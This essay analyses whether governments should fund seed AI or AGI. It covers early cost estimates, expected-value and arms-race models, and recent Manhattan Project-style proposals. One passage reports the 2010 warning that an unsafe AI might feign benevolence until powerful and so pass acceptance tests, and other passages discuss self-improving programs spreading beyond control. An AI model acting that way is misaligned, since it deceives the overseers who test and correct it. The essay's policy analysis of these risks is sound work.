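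He based the 1962 figure on the number of parts in a brain. He wrote that the human cortex has about ten billion neurons, each with perhaps a hundred dendrites, the branches that receive signals. At $500 million, that is five cents a neuron. Electronic components would run about a million times faster than neurons, so he thought his price might be too high.

Good probably set the sum far too low. In 1976 Moravec estimated that the standard research computer was at least 100,000 times too slow to match human vision. Each of these computers cost several hundred thousand dollars, so buying enough of them to match vision alone would have cost tens of billions. Good's sum also seems to include nothing for working out how to connect the parts, which turned out to be the harder problem.

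The other early estimate dates from November 1998, when members of the Extropian mailing list were discussing a claim that someone could automate the world's work for between $1 billion and $100 billion. Yudkowsky, then 19, replied that he could build "a transhuman intelligence" for the same price. He was mostly making fun of the range. He compared it to a builder's promise that a new basement will take two weeks, and said he might have believed $400 billion.

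Another member asked how he would do it and how long it would take. Yudkowsky gave no schedule and called the price "a Pure Intuitive figure", based on how many programmers he thought he would need to implement a design he had put online. The range was wide because he was not sure that a seed AI, which he called a "quick kill", was possible. If it wasn't, he would work up through other ways of raising intelligence, from software that pools people's judgements to brain surgery. The top of the range therefore seems to include the cost of a different project.

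Both men estimated the cost of only the first machine. Good (1966) expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, and he declined to guess what principles they would use. This makes the first machine look like good value, but it also means that whoever paid for it would have had only one chance to influence the design.

### The case for paying to build it

By the time Good wrote, economists had a general argument for spending public money on research. Richard Nelson in 1959 and Kenneth Arrow in 1962 pointed out that a firm that pays for basic research gets only part of the benefit, because other firms can use the results. Suppose a project costs $100 million and is worth $300 million to the world, but the firm can collect only $60 million. The firm will turn it down, even though the world would gain $200 million overall. Seed AI looked like an extreme case, since it was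 decades away from any product and Good expected it to bring "giant strides every month" in medicine, which would benefit nearly everyone.

Deep learning later gave the argument some support. Few companies cared about neural networks in the early 2000s, and Geoffrey Hinton's group relied partly on a modest grant from a Canadian research institute partly funded by governments. The techniques became very valuable to companies that had not paid for the early work.

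But Nelson and Arrow's argument for a subsidy holds only if the side effects are beneficial. If a project earns a firm $50 million in profit and does $300 million of damage to other people, the firm will go ahead and the world will be worse off. In that case the same reasoning supports a tax or a ban. Good saw a mild version of this problem when he wrote that the machines would have to give political and economic advice to make up for "the problems created by their own existence", such as overpopulation once they had eliminated disease, and unemployment once robots did the work. A government can't decide from economics alone whether to subsidise seed AI or forbid it, because the answer depends on how dangerous the machine would be.

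Good also wanted public control, which is separate from public funding. He wanted the United Nations in charge because rival machines might come into conflict, and the UN could in principle have taken over a machine that a company had paid for. A government can also fund a project without giving the public a say in it. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project. Vice President Harry Truman learned of it after Franklin Roosevelt's death made him president.

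The most persistent campaigner for large-scale funding was Ben Goertzel, who helped found the small field of artificial general intelligence (AGI). In 2006 he gave a talk in Helsinki called *Ten Years to a Positive Singularity: If We Really, Really Try*. He thought society had the talent and money to build human-level AI quickly but had never made it a priority, the way America had with the atomic bomb and the Moon landings. But the enthusiasts he helped survey in 2009 doubted that massive funding would do much good, which gave governments good reason to doubt it too.

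### Could money have bought it?

A crash programme works best when the remaining problems are mostly engineering. In 1965 or 1985, AI researchers had no seed AI design for engineers to work from, and McCarthy thought the field needed its Einsteins before its Manhattan Project. The programmes that governments did fund, such as machine translation in the 1960s and Japan's Fifth Generation project in the 1980s, had much more modest aims and still fell short.

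Officials could not have relied on expert forecasts to learn when the odds had improved. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, found that predictions of when human-level AI would arrive did not converge on a date, and that experts had done no better than anyone else.

ARPA hired universities and contractors to build the network that grew into the internet, and a seed-AI programme could have done the same. Some critics add that governments are bad at software because they lack the market's test of what works and can't attract the best programmers, but ARPA's example shows that this is too sweeping. The greater difficulty was that officials would have had no way to tell a promising proposal from a hopeless one, since nobody had built anything similar.

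The money could also have been spent on other things. The campaign that eradicated smallpox between 1967 and the end of the 1970s cost about $300 million, less than Good's central estimate, and has saved millions of lives. Justifying the same spending on a seed AI in 1967 meant explaining why a small chance of an enormous benefit was better than a good chance of a very large one. Someone could in principle have made that argument, but nobody had the numbers to support it.

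Governments could also have waited for computers to get cheaper. If the price of computing halves every four years, as Solomonoff assumed, hardware that cost $10 million in 1985 would cost about $300,000 in 2005 and $10,000 in 2025. A government that waited until 2005 would also have had twenty more years of other people's research to draw on.

Early advocates of public funding seem to have missed what would have been the best safety argument for starting a seed-AI programme early. Yudkowsky and colleagues warned in 2010 that by the time someone wrote the software for a powerful AI, there might be a glut of hardware on which to run many fast copies of it. If so, it would have been safer to find the software while computers were scarce and a self-improving program could not have spread far. The argument fails if nobody can find the software without powerful computers, and the long wait for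 hardware that could run large neural networks suggests that nobody can.

### Which number decides the matter?

A simple calculation shows how these considerations fit together. Suppose that in 1985 a government is thinking about a seed-AI programme, and let:

- *C* be the cost, $10 billion
- *p* be the chance that the programme produces a working seed AI, 1%
- *B* be the benefit if it does and all goes well, $10 trillion, which is somewhat less than the whole world produced in 1985
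- *d* be the chance that a working seed AI leads to disaster
- *L* be what a disaster would cost compared with a success that goes well, $100 trillion

The expected value of the programme is then *p*(*B* − *dL*) − *C*. All of these figures are invented, so their main use is to show how the result changes when they do.

| Cost | Chance of success | Chance that success ends in disaster | Expected value |
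|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1% | 0% | +$90 billion |
| $10 billion | 1% | 5% | +$40 billion |
| $30 billion | 1% | 5% | +$20 billion |
| $10 billion | 0.1% | 5% | −$5 billion |
| $10 billion | 10% | 5% | +$490 billion |
| $10 billion | 1% | 20% | −$110 billion |
| $10 billion | 10% | 20% | −$1,010 billion |

Tripling the cost makes little difference. The chance of success matters more, and if it is low enough, the programme is a waste of money, as the critics said. But if the chance of disaster is above 10%, the programme is not worthwhile at any budget or level of competence, and a higher chance of success makes it worse, as the last two rows show.

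The 10% threshold is *B* divided by *L*, and $100 trillion is a low estimate of *L* for the worst disasters. Nearly five billion people were alive in 1985. If a disaster killed them all and each life were valued at only $1 million, the loss would be about $5 quadrillion and the threshold would fall to 0.2%. Counting future generations as well would lower it further.

The benefit could also be larger. Good wrote in 1965 that human survival depended on building the machine early. This implied that *B* was nearly as large as *L*, because without the machine people would probably destroy themselves anyway, so a programme could be worth a considerable risk. He later suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", which reverses the conclusion even if the cost and the odds of success stay the same. The early discussion of public funding concentrated on price and feasibility, the two factors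 that matter least if the machine is either necessary for survival or likely to cause extinction.

The calculation also assumes that nobody else would ever build a seed AI. Suppose instead that someone else is certain to build one some years later, with a chance of disaster *d*₀. The programme then brings the benefits forward and replaces the later risk with its own, so its expected value is *p*[*B* − (*d* − *d*₀)*L*] − *C*, where *B* is now only the value of having the machine sooner. A programme with a 20% chance of disaster would be a good investment if the alternative was a careless rival with a 40% chance. Most modern arguments for state AI projects depend on the claim that someone worse will otherwise build one first.

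### The value of finding out

The same figures strongly support paying people to study the question. Suppose officials think the chance of disaster is equally likely to be zero or 20%. Building the machine would then lose $10 billion on average, so a sensible government would not build it. If a study could tell officials which figure was right, they would build the machine only if the chance of disaster was zero. They would gain $90 billion half the time, so the study would be worth $45 billion on average. Even a study with a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the answer would be worth $45 million.

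Few useful studies would have cost much. Solomonoff worked out his growth model alone, in five pages. An economist could have collected figures on how research productivity changes as a field matures, and a sociologist could have repeated Michie's poll every few years. Some members of the AAAI panel asked for technical work of this sort in 2009. Armstrong also argued that knowing how reliable AI predictions are would be very valuable, even if the risks turned out to be overblown.

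There are two reasons to discount the $45 million. Researchers in 1985 had no advanced AI to examine, so officials would have learned more from them about how fast an explosion might be than about whether it would end in disaster. A study could also have done harm, because a government convinced by it that an explosion was likely and controllable might well have started the building programme that the study was supposed to evaluate, and its rivals might have done the same.

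### What public money does to a race

Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this danger in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI is safe with probability *s*. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* measures how much each team dislikes another team winning. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

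Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by an amount Δ:

1. The team behind can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's level. Winning in this way is worth about *s* − Δ to it.
2. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*.
3. It will hold back as long as (1 − *e*)*s* is at least *s* − Δ, which means as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*.
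4. The leader therefore can't afford a safety level above Δ/*e*, and the chance of disaster is 1 − Δ/*e*, or zero if the lead is larger than *e*.

If the two teams are bitter enemies (*e* = 1) and the lead is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50%. If public money helps the second team cut the lead to 0.1, the chance rises to 90%. Giving the same money to the leader might widen the lead to 0.8 and reduce the chance to 20%. Halving the enmity would work better still, because a lead of 0.5 would then be enough for full safety.

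A state programme that joins the race as one more team usually makes disaster more likely. If teams' capabilities are spread at random between 0 and 1, the best team's average lead over the next is 1/3 with two teams, 1/4 with three and 1/6 with five. If the teams are bitter enemies, the average chance of disaster therefore rises from 67% to 75% and then to 83%. The model also implies that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities, so openness does not always help.

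These percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that there is a single winner and that every precaution slows development, although safety work may speed up a company whose system keeps breaking its own servers. Still, the model explains why the effect of public money depends on who receives it, and why a programme can be dangerous even if its managers are careful. Before 2012 no two states were racing to build a seed AI. Given how America had responded to Japan's AI plans in the 1980s, it is easy to imagine that a public American project to build one first would have started such a race.

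### Differential technological development

Bostrom had already proposed a principle for choosing what to fund in 2002, when he introduced the term "differential technological development" for a policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He assumed that people will probably invent most useful things sooner or later, so a government can influence the order of inventions more than whether they happen. A vaccine, for example, does much more good if it is ready before the virus spreads.

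For seed AI, the principle means that speeding up safety research is not enough if capability research speeds up more. Suppose that without public money a seed AI would arrive in 2040 and reliable methods of controlling it in 2045. A broad public AI programme that brought seed AI forward to 2032 and the control methods to 2040 would lengthen the period without reliable control from five years to eight. A much smaller programme that paid only for control research, and brought those methods forward to 2039, would eliminate that period.

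The Singularity Institute reached a similar position, although its founders had set out to build a seed AI. By 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues were warning that the first AI able to do research like a person might reach superintelligence before anyone had developed adequate safeguards. They argued that a machine with no hostility to people could still make human survival unlikely if it had other uses for the world's energy. They added that an unsafe AI might pretend to be benevolent until it was powerful. This is a serious problem for a public programme, because such an AI would pass the tests that governments normally run before accepting what they have paid for.

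They did not want to stop AI research. They thought competitive pressure would make a restrictive global treaty hard to enforce, and they hoped someone would eventually build an AI with reliably good aims. For the time being they recommended work whose benefits would build up over the years, such as theoretical research on programs that can rewrite themselves and keep the same goals, models of AI growth and its risks, better forecasting, and ways for countries to avoid an arms race that "the competitor most willing to trade off safety measures for speed" might win. They also admitted that learning how to reduce the risks would become easier as advanced AI came closer. That counts against a large safety programme in 1965 or 1985, but not against paying for a few dozen researchers.

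In practice, it is hard to fund safety research without also making AI more capable. The institute's list includes research on copying human brains in software, which might produce a machine with familiar human motives but might also teach AI designers how brains work. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them concerned about safety, trained AI systems on people's judgements of which behaviour was better. The technique later made language models much better at following instructions, which helped turn them into successful products. A ministry that had paid for it as safety research would have sped up the whole industry.

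### The Manhattan Project analogy returns

In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, asked for almost exactly what Goertzel had wanted. The first recommendation in its annual report was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. It defined AGI as a system that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine. It proposed long-term contracts for AI and data-centre companies and top military priority for their supplies. The commission did not specify a cost, and its main reason was competition with China. In terms of the earlier calculation, it assumed that a Chinese machine would be much worse for Americans than an American one, but it did not discuss how likely either was to end in disaster.

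Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang objected in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) that such a project rests on the assumption that rivals would do nothing while America gained a permanent advantage or lost control of its machine. They thought a rival would be more likely to sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by striking the data centres, which are too large to hide from satellites. They called the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and thought states should rely on it for deterrence. They still wanted the government to fund domestic production of chips and drones.

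Their objection to an open bid for dominance is convincing, but the deterrent they propose is less so, because it requires each side to notice when the other is getting close to dominance. Even METR, working inside Anthropic at the company's invitation, could give only a wide range for how much progress there had sped up. A foreign intelligence service would have much less information, so its government could attack too late or for no reason.

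Others proposed a lighter form of state support. In a July 2025 Washington Examiner article, *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI*, the economist Sebastien Laye suggested that the US government copy its partnership with drug companies that had produced Covid vaccines within a year. He cited a workshop on the government's role, attended by six professional forecasters and five policy experts. The participants were sceptical of direct state management because the expertise is now in a few private laboratories, but they thought those laboratories badly needed help against foreign spies.

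Laye wanted an AI that could do ten years' worth of AI research in one, and he was certain that the right coordination would achieve it within a year. He gave no calculation to support this. Seed AI had neither the decades of prior research nor the clear test of success that vaccine makers had in 2020. The AI Impacts surveys also placed the start of an intelligence explosion at roughly a tenfold acceleration of AI research, so Laye was asking the government to pay for the start of one. His list of the government's tasks included protection from spies but nothing on keeping the resulting system under control.

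On 24 November 2025, President Trump signed an order creating a more conventional programme, the Genesis Mission, and compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The order directed the Department of Energy to combine federal scientific data with the national laboratories' supercomputers, train AI models on the data, and develop AI agents that can test hypotheses and automate research. The stated priorities include nuclear energy, biotechnology, new materials and semiconductors. Nelson and Arrow's argument supports funding this kind of shared resource, since no single company would pay to organise the government's data for everyone. The mission is not a project to build AGI, although better chips and automated research could both speed up AI development.

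### Bostrom's case for companies

In a 2025 paper, Bostrom proposes leaving the work to companies and changing who owns them. In his "open global investment" model, one or more AGI companies sell shares to people and governments worldwide. The host country regulates the companies but promises not to seize them or tax them punitively. Bostrom says the current situation is fairly close to this, and that he is partly arguing against nationalisation.

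He gives three reasons. Property law is old and well tested, unlike any institution governments might invent for AGI. Wide ownership would give powerful people in many countries a personal interest in leaving the companies alone and offer America's rivals a share of the profits as an alternative to racing. Existing companies could also adopt the model quickly, which matters if AGI is close.

Bostrom also thinks a company could be fairer than a state project. An American national project would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). Even if every American had an equal stake, a national project would score about 0.96 worldwide, while world share ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. Taxes on the companies' profits would spread the benefits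 further.

The comparison works better for money than for power. Bostrom's example includes shares with one, ten and a thousand votes, and he suggests that the founders might get some of the thousand-vote shares. If founders held 1% of the company in those shares and everyone else held one-vote shares, the founders would have 91% of the votes. He says that the numbers are only illustrative and that voting rights should ideally be spread widely, but the incentives he relies on give the founders no reason to agree to spread them.

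He objects that the powerful countries and investors who would have to pay for Good's single machine under the United Nations have little reason to do so. An agreement could take many years, and a project with staff from nearly 200 countries would find it hard to keep secrets. As far as he knew, no government or international body was running a leading AGI project in 2025. These are good reasons to expect that the proposal won't be carried out, but they don't show that it's a bad idea.

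Public money is still part of the model. In the single-company version, governments might give the company a large lead through subsidies, tax breaks, and limits on its competitors' access to chips. *Racing to the Precipice*, which Bostrom co-wrote, shows why a large lead could be valuable if the leader uses it for safety. Bostrom also accepts that ordinary regulation would be too slow during an intelligence explosion. Officials might have to work inside the company or run it jointly with its managers, which would make the arrangement fairly similar to a state project. He concedes that China would probably continue its own projects even if it owned shares in an American one.

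### What remains of the old arguments

Private companies now spend far more than the early estimates. In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres over four years. That is more than the $400 billion Yudkowsky had said he might believe, although the data centres are for AI of every kind. The argument that markets will underfund powerful AI no longer applies, and a government that subsidised it today would mostly be paying companies for work they already wanted to do.

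The same economic argument still supports public funding for safety research and for studying an intelligence explosion. A reliable finding about how fast AI is improving itself is useful to everyone, including a company's competitors, so no company can charge what it is worth. Each company also has a reason to keep its data private, as Anthropic did with much of METR's evidence. Britain has treated this work as a job for government since 2023, when it set aside £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which tests companies' models.

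Private funding makes the argument about disasters more pressing, because shareholders can lose only what they have invested. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of building a seed AI for $10 billion, and would earn $1 trillion if it went well. If the company counts only its own money, the gamble is profitable as long as the chance that the AI would cause a disaster is below 90%. For the world as a whole, on the figures used earlier, the gamble is worth taking only if that chance is below about 10%. Bostrom expects shareholders to care about more than profit because they live on the same planet as everyone else. But the gap between the two thresholds is so large that, without regulation, avoiding gambles that are bad for the world would depend mostly on shareholders' good sense.

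The objection about arms races also still holds, and it now applies to nationalisation. A Manhattan-style project that merged the American companies would leave fewer teams at home and could widen the lead over China, which would lower the risk in the race model. But China would also see that America was trying to win outright. If a merger doubled the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 but also doubled the enmity from 0.5 to 1, the chance of disaster in the model would stay at 60%.
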